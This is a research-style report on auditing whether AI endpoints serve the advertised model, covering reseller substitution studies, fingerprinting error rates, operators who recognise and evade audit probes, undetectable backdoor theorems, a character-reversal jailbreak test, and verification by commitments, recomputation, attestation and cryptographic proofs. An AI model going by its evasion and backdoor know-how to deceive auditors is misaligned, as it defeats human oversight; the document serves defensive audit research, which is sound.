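The share of hosts that fail depends heavily on the test. Using IRIS, Zhang and colleagues flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same model, and attributed the differences to quantization and to kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic. KBF, which ignores small changes, flagged none of the nine quantized hosts its developers tried. A failure rate therefore means little without the size of the smallest change the test can detect.

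Bruckner's most striking match was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own flagship model, and an open Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Their answers were 0.141 apart, while the median distance between two samples from a single model was 0.140. Writer may have built Palmyra X5 from the Qwen weights, which would not be a substitution because customers would still receive the product they ordered. The only dispute would then be about how Writer describes the model's origin. One-word answers can't show how much further training Writer did, if any.

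### Unofficial resellers

Customers who can't buy access to a closed model because of its price or their country often turn to unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied resellers that use their own accounts with the model makers and don't document where they send requests. Among papers from two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects whose public code called a language model through an interface, and 21 of these used such a reseller. They then searched GitHub for these resellers' addresses and found 17 resellers in the code of 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time of writing.

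Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers, using LLMmap with an updated library. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model:

| Advertised model | Closest match (number of endpoints) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B (2) |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 (1) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B (1), GPT-4o (1) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2) |
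| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat (2) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B (1), DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1) |

Model Equality Testing reported broadly similar results, detecting differences from the official services in 40 of 66 comparisons. Each of the three resellers was compared 22 times, and they failed 19, 14 and 7 of those comparisons.

Some of these cases look like cost-cutting. One reseller's DeepSeek-Reasoner matched the DeepSeek version that doesn't reason before it answers, and scored 39 percentage points below the official service on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. But four of the 11 matches were to a larger or newer model than the advertised one, which cost-cutting doesn't easily explain. LLMmap may have confused closely related models, or the reseller may have sent requests to whichever model was available.

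The identification of GLM-4-9B is the least certain part of the GPT-5 result. Accuracy on AIME fell by only 2 to 8 points at the two endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3.3% on the same questions, so a 9-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have come so close to GPT-5. The match was also poor, with the two endpoints at distances of 20.9 and 23.5 from their nearest library entry, compared with 13.1 for the official GPT-5. A model missing from the library or a mixture of models would explain this better. Model Equality Testing rejected both endpoints on both benchmarks it used, so they did differ from the official service in some way.

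All three resellers' endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet their accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, compared with 83.8% on the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. If so, customers were not getting the service they paid for, even though the weights were correct. The near-identical drops in accuracy might also mean that all three resellers bought from the same supplier, though accuracy figures can't confirm that.

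Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no significant relation between price and lost accuracy, although they could easily have missed one in a sample this small.

### Hardware, software and bugs

Hosts offering the same model can differ widely even when nobody has demonstrated a substitution. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites evaluations by the Chinese company Moonshot AI of hosts offering its open-weight model, Kimi K2. Some hosts were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference in their tool calls, which are the model's requests to run outside programs. These statistics are coarse, and a host can get tool calls wrong because its software formats the prompt or reads the output incorrectly.

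Leshin and colleagues monitored a later version of the model at several hosts in November 2025. Nearly every round of questions triggered an alarm at DeepInfra, while none did at Moonshot's own endpoint. A single substitution would normally trigger one alarm, after which the host would look stable again. Constant alarms suggest ongoing variation, which could come from spreading requests over different machines. Each host's answers were also distinctive enough to identify it. When the researchers compared fingerprints collected on 27 and 28 November, each host's fingerprint was closest to its own from the other day, although all the hosts advertised the same model.

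In December 2025, the same program flagged a change at Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a physical server had failed and that the company had moved to a different hardware provider. The alarm was correct because the answers had changed, but only the host could explain why, and an auditor who reported a new model would have been wrong.

Bugs can be just as misleading, and operators may take weeks to find them. The first of Anthropic's three 2025 faults began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers. Users complained early that month, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation and didn't open an investigation until late August. It began deploying a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, and the fix reached Amazon's service on 18 September. Anthropic's benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often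 recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

An outside auditor would also have struggled to detect the routing fault. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, so an auditor who sent 59 independent queries would have had only a 38% chance of reaching a wrong server at all. The queries would not have been independent, because a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

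The fault also differed between platforms. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but it never affected more than 0.18% on Amazon's service. An auditor comparing Anthropic's service with Amazon's at the end of August could have found a real difference and wrongly inferred that one was running a cheaper model. Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers have no independent evidence of this.

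### When the model tested is not the one released

A published score sometimes belongs to a different model from the one people can use. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users vote between the answers of two models. The announcement described the leaderboard entry as an experimental chat version, which was not the version Meta released for download. Because the released weights were public, an auditor could have run that model and compared its answers with the leaderboard entry's, even if Meta had not mentioned the difference.

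Researchers can create the same mismatch without knowing it. HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, evaluates models through other companies' endpoints, so any change a host makes can affect the published scores. The 187 papers that used unofficial resellers have a more serious problem, because readers can't tell which model produced the results. Zhang and colleagues withhold the papers' titles to protect the authors' reputations. They don't infer misconduct, because no norm required researchers to check their endpoints when most of the papers were written.

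Safety research is particularly vulnerable to misleading results from resellers. Zhang and colleagues tried to make Gemini 2.5 Flash answer harmful requests by reversing the characters in each sentence. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, responses from the official service scored 0.90, while those from the resellers' endpoints scored 0.67 to 0.68. A researcher using one of those resellers would have reported that the model was safer than it is.

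### How often a failed test means substitution

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 endpoints with Bruckner's method, which has an equal error rate of 7.3%, and 50 of them run a substitute model. The test would flag about 46 of those 50, but also about 69 of the 950 endpoints that run the advertised model. Only about 40% of the 115 flagged endpoints would therefore be running a substitute.

In general, if $b$ is the share of endpoints that run a substitute, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $m$ the miss rate, then

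$$P(\text{substitute} \mid \text{failed test}) = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)a}$$

Zhang and colleagues measured $a$ and $m$ for LLMmap and Model Equality Testing on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three running substitutes. LLMmap had 3% false alarms and 5% misses, and Model Equality Testing had 4.7% and 18.7%. The table shows how likely a failed test is to mean substitution:

| Endpoints running a substitute | One-word answers | LLMmap | Model Equality Testing |
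|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 24% | 15% |
| 5% | 40% | 63% | 48% |
| 20% | 76% | 89% | 81% |
| 40% | 89% | 95% | 92% |

If anonymous resellers substitute models more often than large cloud companies do, a failed test is therefore more likely to mean substitution when the endpoint belongs to a reseller. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 reseller endpoints would be expected to fail by mistake, so sampling error can't explain 11 failures. But three honest endpoints are too few to show how often LLMmap wrongly flags honest services that use different hardware or settings. Bruckner's 7.3% is similarly optimistic when the reference comes from another host.

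A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first. If 5% of services substitute models and each test has a 7.3% error rate, failing a second test raises the probability of substitution from 40% to 89%. Repeating the same test doesn't provide this independence when a hidden system prompt or a different processor caused the first false alarm, because it will probably cause another. A different kind of test, such as KBF's factual questions, is more useful because it tolerates many of these harmless differences.

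Passing is more informative when substitution is rare. In the example with 1,000 endpoints, about 884 pass, and about four of those run a substitute.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers avoid an endpoint if it fails any one of four checks: LLMmap, Model Equality Testing, the stability of its scores and response times, and the operator's legal identity. This rule is sensible for choosing a supplier, since rejecting an honest one does little harm, but it is a poor basis for an accusation because each check adds to the chance of flagging an honest endpoint. If the first two checks err independently, those two alone would flag 7.6% of honest endpoints.

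### What a report of a failure should contain

Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish the endpoint's full address, the advertised model version, the date and the price tier, along with results from at least three separate runs. They also recommend releasing the raw answers with each request's response time, token count and any log-probabilities, so that others can repeat the analysis. To judge an accusation of substitution, a reader also needs:

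- the source of the reference answers, when the auditor collected them, and any known differences in settings or hardware;
- the test's threshold and its false-alarm rate on honest endpoints, including honest endpoints at other hosts;
- the number of endpoints tested, including those that passed;
- the size of the difference, next to typical distances between honest hosts and between different models;
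- the result of a second test of a different kind;
- the innocent causes the auditor checked, and the operator's reply.

Audits should claim only what their evidence supports. A failed two-sample test shows only that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the reference. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence "consistent with model substitution" only when a fingerprint also matches a specific other model, and they add that such a match doesn't prove which model is running or what the operator intended.

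Auditors also have to decide when to contact the operator. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during the study because a warning could have changed how the endpoints behaved. Bruckner published without notifying the companies and invited them to contest the data afterwards. An auditor can collect all the answers first, so that a warning can't affect them, and then ask for an explanation before publishing, so that a host like Parasail can report a failed server.

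## When the operator tries to pass with another model

An operator who holds the verified model can pass an audit dishonestly in two ways. The operator can recognise the auditor's probes and answer them with the verified model, while serving customers a substitute. Or the operator can serve everyone a substitute that behaves like the verified model on every input the auditor tries.

### Recognising the auditor

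Suppose the operator answers a share $r$ of the auditor's probes with the claimed model, and a share $s$ of ordinary requests. Whatever rule it uses to sort individual requests,

$$r - s \leq TV(\text{probes}, \text{ordinary requests})$$

where $TV$ is the total variation distance, applied here to requests instead of answers. If probes and ordinary requests have the same distribution, the distance is zero, and the operator can't treat probes any better than it treats its customers. If the distance is 0.1 and the operator wants to send 90% of ordinary requests to the substitute, then $s$ is 10% and $r$ is at most 20%. At least 80% of the probes still reach the substitute.

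A large distance lets the operator answer most probes with the claimed model, so the auditor needs more probes to collect the same evidence. As with random mixing, answering 98% of probes this way multiplies the number needed by 50 if every substitute answer is recognisable, and by 2,500 for a distribution test. If the operator answers every probe with the claimed model, the auditor cannot detect the substitution with any number of probes.

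The inequality applies to one request at a time. A hundred requests from one account may reveal an auditor even if no single request would. Fang and colleagues assume that a relay may choose a model based on the user's account, the time of the request or the requested settings, as well as the question.

Companies have watched regulators in this way before. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up, which made the library look cleaner without any systematic filtering.

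Probes that are good at revealing small changes are also easier to recognise. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, prove this for models that return only a label. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that a modification changes the answer to a probe, minus the same probability for an ordinary input. Then

$$TV \geq |\Delta|, \qquad \text{best balanced accuracy} \geq \frac{1 + |\Delta|}{2}$$

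Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of probes that a sorting rule catches and the share of ordinary inputs that it leaves alone. The result holds because a rule can use the difference in how often answers change to tell the two groups apart. If modifications change the answers to 40% of probes and 2% of ordinary inputs, the difference $\Delta$ is 0.38, and the best rule has a balanced accuracy of at least 69%.

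Hoque and colleagues estimated $\Delta$ for five published ways of making sensitive probes for image classifiers, using 270 modified models. The averages ran from 0.059 to 0.423, which guarantees that a detector can reach a balanced accuracy of 53% to 71%, depending on the method. Actual detectors did much better, with an average AUC of at least 0.989 against each of the five methods when the operator knew which one the auditor used.

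At that level, sensitive probes can be worse than ordinary questions. Suppose the operator in the example recognises 98% of the probes and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. A probe then exposes the substitution 0.8% of the time (2% of 40%), and an ordinary input does so 1.98% of the time. In experiments by Hoque and colleagues, all five methods likewise ended up needing more queries than ordinary pictures would. They did not test language models, but some of the most sensitive tests for language models use unusual requests that would be easy to pick out, such as the single letter "x" that LT sends every hour.

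### Differences that the auditor never meets

An operator doesn't have to recognise probes if the substitute almost never behaves differently. Suppose it differs from the verified model on one input in a million. The chance that $n$ random probes all miss the difference is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

With 100,000 probes, the substitute has a 90.5% chance of escaping detection because no probe hits an input on which it differs from the original model. The auditor would need about 3 million probes for a 95% chance of hitting at least one such input. If the model samples its answers, the auditor might then have to repeat that input many times to notice the difference.

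Such a rare difference can still matter, because someone who knows the right inputs can send them at any time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company makes the model approve any application that contains a secret signal, such as a pattern in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong, because genuine applications almost never contain the signal. The company can then sell the secret to applicants.

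Even cleverly chosen questions can fail to reveal the signal. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, someone can alter any classifier so that no efficient tester who can query both the original and the altered version will find a single input on which they differ. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and cryptographers commonly assume they exist, though nobody has proved it. Efficient testers are those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and they include any that an auditor could use in practice. Whoever holds the secret key, however, can get the altered answer for any input by changing the input slightly.

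The theorem rules out several remedies. Adapting each question to earlier answers doesn't help, nor does having a reference copy, since the tester in the theorem can already query the original. Benchmarks fail because the altered model scores practically the same as the original. Even seeing some of the secret inputs doesn't let the tester construct new ones, though a leaked example would still be valuable evidence, since an auditor could send it to both versions and show that the answers differ.

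No query test can therefore guarantee that an endpoint agrees with the verified model on every input. But the theorem does not show that an operator can swap in a quite different model undetected. The altered version has to match the original on practically all ordinary inputs, or a tester would find a difference by chance. It also still does everything the original does, so it is no cheaper to run. The theorem describes an operator who wants secret control over a few answers, rather than one who wants to serve a cheap model to paying customers.

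The theorem also concerns testers who can't read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of undetectability "relatively weak", and an inspector who has the weights might find the alteration. They prove a stronger result for two simple kinds of neural network, where even an inspector with the weights and the training data can't detect the alteration. Their proofs cover only classifiers and don't show how often anyone alters models in this way.

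*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if an attacker plants hidden behaviour only through the labels of doctored training examples, a defender who has the weights can work out the rule that triggers it, using no more labelled examples than the attacker did. This doesn't help an auditor who can only send queries. The result also doesn't cover an operator who controls the weights and alters them directly.

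Users can sometimes protect themselves without detecting anything. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method in which the user adds random noise to an input, sends several noisy versions and averages the answers, so that small secret changes to the input lose their effect. This takes only a few queries, so it would work through an endpoint. But the user has to know roughly how large the secret change is, and an operator who knows how much noise users add can make a larger change. Averaging also doesn't help the auditor identify which model is running.

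### Results against hostile operators

Researchers have also tested existing methods against operators who try to defeat them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues report attack success rates of at least 94% against nine of ten schemes for proving ownership, including Chain & Hash, Perinucleus sampling and ProFLingo, and 65% against the tenth, which relies on a statistical watermark. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) report that weaker models passed four auditing methods while remaining useful for ordinary tasks.

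The operators in the ownership study had a stolen model and wanted the test to find no match. The weaker models instead had to produce a false match, which is what an operator needs to pass an inspector's check with a model other than the one it claims to run.

Zhang, Li and Wang also prove a limit on this kind of imitation. A weight matrix has a rank, the number of independent directions in which it can act. If the strong model's matrix has rank $k_1$, the weak model's has rank $k_2$, and cheap fine-tuning adds a correction of rank $c$, the corrected matrix still differs from the strong one in at least

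$$k_1 - k_2 - c$$

directions. With ranks of 4,096 and 2,048 and a correction of rank 16, at least 2,032 directions remain uncorrected, so some inputs must give different results. The proof compares single matrices, and it doesn't show which questions would expose a weak model or how many an auditor would need. Zhang, Li and Wang show that the error can be small when an auditor's questions are all of one simple kind, because then a small correction covers most of what the auditor tests.

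### Probes that look like ordinary traffic

The most direct defense against an evasive operator is to make probes hard to distinguish from customers' requests. The rank test by Zhu and colleagues uses real users' prompts and sends each one only once, partly because an operator that caches earlier prompts could notice repeats. They allow for an operator whose choice of model depends on the prompt and on earlier requests, but they calculated the test's statistical power for random substitution, so those figures don't measure how well an operator could pick out the probes.

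Bruckner also relies on everyday questions, such as asking for a random colour. A single such question would attract no attention, but a 16-cell audit repeats each one 15 times and requires a one-word answer. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions and mixing them with ordinary traffic, but leaves it to future work to test whether rewording changes the distribution of answers. If it does, the auditor will need new reference answers for each wording.

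Hoque and colleagues tried to make sensitive probes look more like ordinary pictures. This made the probes harder for the detectors to recognise, but the new probes were also less sensitive, or the search for them failed more often. The auditor needed nearly as many queries with the more heavily disguised kind as with ordinary pictures.

### Fresh probes for every audit

Auditors can also avoid reusing probes. The KBF method can generate new factual questions privately before each audit, so an operator can't prepare by memorising a published list. For agents that use outside programs, auditors can also test which tools the model chooses. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a task such as scheduling a meeting, offers it several equivalent tools, and records which one it picks. These choices distinguished all 630 pairs of different models tested. When an operator replayed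 the claimed model's choices on probes it already knew, the substitution was undetectable on those probes, but new probes exposed it.

New probes of a familiar kind offer less protection against an operator who has learned to recognise the kind. Hoque and colleagues tested their detectors only on probes that the detectors had never seen, and still got the high scores described above. The detectors did worse when the auditor's whole method was new to them:

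| Method for making probes | Share recognised, method known | Share recognised, method new to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| PublicCheck | 98.1% | 54.4% |
| MiSentry | 96.1% | 65.7% |
| The other three | More than 99% | At least 98% |

If the operator recognises 98.1% of PublicCheck probes, the auditor needs about 53 times as many as against an operator who recognises none. If the operator recognises 54.4%, the auditor needs only about 2.2 times as many. Inventing a new kind of probe can therefore help far more than making new examples of an old kind, although it made almost no difference in three of the five cases.

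Zhang, Li and Wang argue that others can't check an audit unless the auditor publishes its method, so they assume that the operator knows both the kind of question and how the auditor scores the answers. To keep the method secret until the audit is done, an auditor could publish a dated commitment to it, run the audit, and then reveal the details. As with a trigger pair, the method would no longer be fully secret after its first use.

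### Encrypted fingerprints

Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, use encryption so that revealing one trigger pair doesn't spoil the rest. Their method has four steps:

1. A registration authority picks a secret key of 32 hexadecimal digits, which gives about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities, and uses it to build an encoder, a program that scrambles text.
2. The owner trains the model to turn scrambled texts back into the originals. The training answers include an error-correcting code, extra symbols that make it possible to repair a damaged answer.
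3. In a dispute, a judge scrambles a text chosen by the authority and sends it to the suspect endpoint.
4. The judge repairs the reply and measures its similarity to the original text. A score above a set threshold counts as a match.

The encoder stays outside the model, so a thief who has the weights still lacks part of the secret. The judge uses a new text in each dispute, and knowing the old pairs shouldn't help anyone remove the mark. Xiong and colleagues report that the method succeeded every time on 12 models against more than ten kinds of attack, some of which reduced the success rate of earlier methods to zero. The developers ran these tests themselves, and part of their security proof treats the encoder as a simple linear network.

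iSeal is for an owner whose stolen model is running on somebody else's servers, where the thief wants to avoid a match. An inspector faces a different threat, because an operator who claims to run the marked model wants a match and can get one by sending the scrambled texts to a genuine copy. Scrambled text also probably looks unlike anything a customer would write, so it is a poor choice for a secret inspection.

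### Audits that hide what they check

Godinot and colleagues take a different approach, in which the operator knows about the audit but not which answers count. Their example is a test of whether a classifier gives positive results equally often to two groups of people. In an ordinary audit, the operator can cheat with very few false answers. With 400 questions, half for each group, changing two answers hides a gap of one percentage point.

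The auditor can include $k$ questions to which it already knows the classifier's true answers. If the operator falsifies $m$ of $n$ answers, and $q$ is the probability that it fails to spot a known question, the chance of catching it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

With 20 known questions that the operator can't spot, the auditor has only a 10% chance of catching the operator if two answers out of 400 are false, but an 88% chance if 40 are. The protocol aims to force the operator to falsify more answers.

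The auditor has the operator answer many more questions than the auditor will check, and fix its answers in advance by sending a short digest of them. The auditor then collects a subset of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading database entries without revealing which ones. The operator can't concentrate its false answers on the questions being checked, so it has to spread many more of them over the whole set. The protocol requires the operator's cooperation, and Godinot and colleagues work it out in detail only for classifiers with two possible answers.

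Hiding which answers the auditor will read would do little to stop an operator from concealing a substitute model. In the fairness audit, the operator has only an unfair classifier and must invent each false answer. But an operator that holds the verified model can use it to answer the entire set, so every answer is genuine whichever ones the auditor reads.

### A reseller and a state

Resellers and governments have different reasons to cheat. A reseller wants to save money, so every ordinary request it answers with the claimed model is a loss. If the substitute costs a share $c$ of what the claimed model costs to run, the operator's average cost per request, as a share of the honest cost, is

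$$s + (1-s)c$$

If the substitute costs a tenth as much, a reseller that answers 5% of ordinary requests honestly pays 14.5% of what it would cost to answer them all honestly. Answering half of them honestly is safer but raises that to 55%. The reseller therefore wants to keep $s$, the share of ordinary requests it answers honestly, low. Since $r$, the share for probes, can't exceed $s$ by more than the distance between probes and ordinary requests, well-disguised probes will often reach the substitute.

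A state that wants to hide a model has no such reason to keep $s$ low. It might use an unapproved model for one request in 10,000 and answer the rest with the verified one. Then $s$ is 99.99%, and the inequality places no useful limit on $r$. Even perfectly disguised probes would nearly always get answers from the verified model. A state can also pay to keep both models running all the time.

Fang and colleagues put the cost of one KBF audit of GPT-6 Astra at about $0.67, once the auditor has prepared the reference answers. An operator who serves another model but recognises the audit can buy genuine GPT-6 Astra answers for about the same amount. The low price lets auditors test more often, but it also makes a pass cheap to fake.

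Much of the published work assumes an operator who is trying to save money. *API-TAIL* (2026), for example, is a test for providers that cut costs by sending some requests to a cheaper model. The table shows how the main claims depend on that assumption:

| Source | Claim | What changes if the operator can afford both models |
|---|---|---|
| Bruckner | Imitating a model's answers to any everyday question amounts to running it | The operator can run the claimed model for the auditor and another for selected users |
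| Fang and colleagues | KBF detects all "economically relevant" substitutions | The claim leaves out substitutes from a higher price tier, and offers no security if the operator recognises every probe |
| *API-TAIL* | An audit can detect a cheaper model that answers a small share of requests | The substitute may not be cheaper, and the operator may choose the requests with care |
| Zhang, Li and Wang | A cheaply fine-tuned small model can't imitate a large one on all inputs | The operator can use an equally large model, or alter the verified one |

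Bruckner says the method makes cheating more expensive but offers no cryptographic guarantee. That standard is reasonable for checking a reseller, who will probably stop cheating when it is no longer profitable, but weak for an inspector whose opponent is willing to pay for both models.

The study of ownership schemes by Nasery and colleagues also assumes that the host has no other model as good as the stolen one, since otherwise it would have little reason to steal. Attacks by a host with more resources could therefore succeed more often than the study reports.

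The theorems by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Hoque and colleagues don't depend on the operator's budget, but both describe limits on the auditor. A state could also keep the verified model running at the inspected endpoint and run the other model on separate servers whose address the inspector doesn't know. Every test of the endpoint would then correctly identify the verified model, and none could reveal the other one.

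## What has to be added to queries for a firm answer

An operator who can afford to run two models can pass any test that consists only of questions. For a firm answer, the auditor needs the operator to provide something besides replies:

| The operator adds | What the auditor can then check | Whom or what the auditor has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commitment to the weights | Whether two sets of weights are identical | Whoever vouches that the commitment belongs to the claimed model | Almost none |
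| The weights, given to a verifier | Whether a particular answer came from them | The verifier, who sees the weights and the customers' questions | Running the model again on the chosen answers |
| An attestation by secure hardware | What software and weights a machine has loaded | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machine | Suitable chips and software that outsiders can inspect |
| A cryptographic proof | Whether a particular answer came from the committed weights | The proof system and the program that checks it | At present, 70 to 95 times the processor time of reading the same text |

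### A published commitment

The operator can commit to a model by publishing a hash of its weights file. The hash doesn't help anyone reconstruct the weights, so an inspector who examines a model on its maker's premises can compute the hash there and leave without a copy of the weights.

A commitment, which is a published hash of the model's weights, fixes which weights later evidence has to match. It doesn't show which model is running, because the operator can publish the hash of the verified model and serve a substitute. A quantized copy has a different hash from the original, so the operator needs a separate commitment for each version it serves.

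Customers also have to know that the commitment belongs to the right model. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that they need to get it from a trusted party other than the service they are checking. Otherwise an operator could publish the commitment for a small model under the name of a large one, and every later proof would still be valid.

### Recomputing answers

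A verifier who holds the weights can run the model on a customer's question and compare the result with the answer the customer received. An exact comparison often fails even when the server is honest, because rounding and sampling can change the output. Karvonen and colleagues reduce both problems with Token-DiFR, a method in which the operator and the verifier share the random numbers used for sampling.

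Most serving programs sample a token by adding random noise to every token's score and picking the highest total. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ the temperature and $g_i$ the noise, the total is

$$u_i = z_i + T g_i$$

The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole random sequence. A verifier with the same seed can reproduce the noise and calculate which token should have won. If that token is $\hat{t}$ and the operator returned $t^*$, the margin of disagreement is

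$$\delta = u_{\hat{t}} - u_{t^*}$$

Suppose two tokens have scores of 5.0 and 4.8, the temperature is 1, and the noise is 0.3 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The totals are 5.3 and 5.7, so the second token should be selected. If the operator returned the first, $\delta$ is 0.4. Rounding could easily produce a margin of 0.01, but it is a less likely explanation for 0.4. The verifier caps extreme margins, averages the margins over many tokens, and compares the result with the range found on trusted machines.

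With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the researchers' tests, and where they differed, usually only two or three tokens were possible. Two-sample tests constrain the output much less, because a model can give countless different answers that fit its distribution. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit copies from the original with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, it also detected a wrong seed, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, within a few thousand tokens. The small temperature change was harder to detect on a larger Qwen model when the honest runs came from two kinds of Nvidia processor, because the verifier then had to tolerate more variation.

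Recomputing an answer takes less work than generating it, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel, often three to five times as fast. Rechecking 1% of all answers would therefore take about 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing that produced them.

This approach also removes the need for disguised probes. The verifier can check answers that customers have already received, so the operator can't pass the check by treating only the auditor's requests honestly.

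Anyone can recompute the answers of an open-weight model. Karvonen and colleagues did so in a small study of companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B, using temperature 0 so that they didn't need a seed. For a closed model, the maker has to give the weights to a verifier it trusts not to leak them, and it is unlikely to trust a rival state.

Some methods need no seed. Instead, the operator sends a compressed record of the model's internal values with each answer. *TOPLOC* uses the 128 largest values from the last hidden layer. Its developers report that it detected every changed model, prompt or number format they tried, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues dispute the result for number formats, saying that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantization. Their version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit copies from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data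 than existing methods.

These records don't prove that the claimed model wrote the answer. An operator can write the answer with a cheaper model, run the claimed model once over the finished text, and send the genuine internal values from that run. If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much and the claimed model processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text, the operator pays 30% to 43% of the cost of writing the answer with the claimed model. Token-DiFR closes this loophole by checking which tokens the claimed model would have chosen, provided that the operator can't pick the seed after generating the answer.

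### Attestation by secure hardware

With attestation, the weights can stay on the operator's machine and a chip vouches for them. The designs vary, but a typical check has four steps:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. That software then hashes the weights it loads.
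3. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The number prevents the operator from replaying an old statement.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published software and the commitment to the weights.

The signed statement should also include an encryption key that only the attested machine holds. Without it, the operator could show the auditor a genuine statement from one machine and answer customers from another.

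Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models on such hardware, says this can show customers that they are getting the exact weights a publisher released and not a silently quantized version. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a related design that Anthropic published with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025. A security chip measures each stage of startup, and a separate server releases decryption keys only if the measurements are right. Anthropic called the design "just a sketch of our research to start a conversation".

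The chip doesn't need to prove each answer separately, so attestation can cover all of a machine's traffic. Its weakness is that it depends on the machine's physical security. According to noze, Nvidia's paper on its H100 processor lists sophisticated physical attacks among those the chip's protection doesn't cover. That may be acceptable to a cloud customer, since the provider has little reason to take its own chips apart. But a state under inspection has the chips in its own buildings and may have laboratories that can extract a signing key. The inspectors also have to trust the chip maker, which may be based in one of the rival countries.

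### FlashProve

A cryptographic proof lets someone without a model's weights check that those weights produced an answer, even if the operator's hardware is entirely untrustworthy. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, built with researchers from MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the intended process, in which a provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

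It may seem impossible to check a huge calculation without repeating it, but simple versions of the trick are easy to follow. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose an operator claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

A checker picks a random vector, such as (1, 2), multiplies it by the second matrix to get (17, 23), and multiplies that by the first to get (63, 143). Multiplying the claimed result by (1, 2) also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the operator had changed the 50 to 51, the last step would have given (63, 145). For matrices with $n$ rows and columns, this takes about $n^2$ multiplications, while the ordinary method takes $n^3$. If each entry of the vector is one of $p$ equally likely values, a wrong result passes with probability at most $1/p$.

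The checker can't see the weights, so a proof of inference must also show, without revealing them, that the operator used the committed ones. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), FlashProve uses hash functions to turn an interactive proof into a file that anyone can check later. In such designs, the checker's random choices usually come from a hash of what the operator has already fixed, so the operator can't adjust its results to suit them.

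With FlashProve, the operator first spends about 39 minutes preparing a commitment that covers about 16 million requests, then produces a proof for each request. Anyone who has the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these figures:

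| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving, one Nvidia H100 processor | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the commitment, downloaded once | 6.5 MB |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof, 24 threads | About 17 seconds |
| Time to check a proof, one thread | About 21 seconds |

The speed depends on proving many requests together. Razzaq reports 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 requests, but only 17 for a single request. Maverick is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The prover works on about 17 billion parameters at a time and loads them from main memory in pieces, so one processor is enough.

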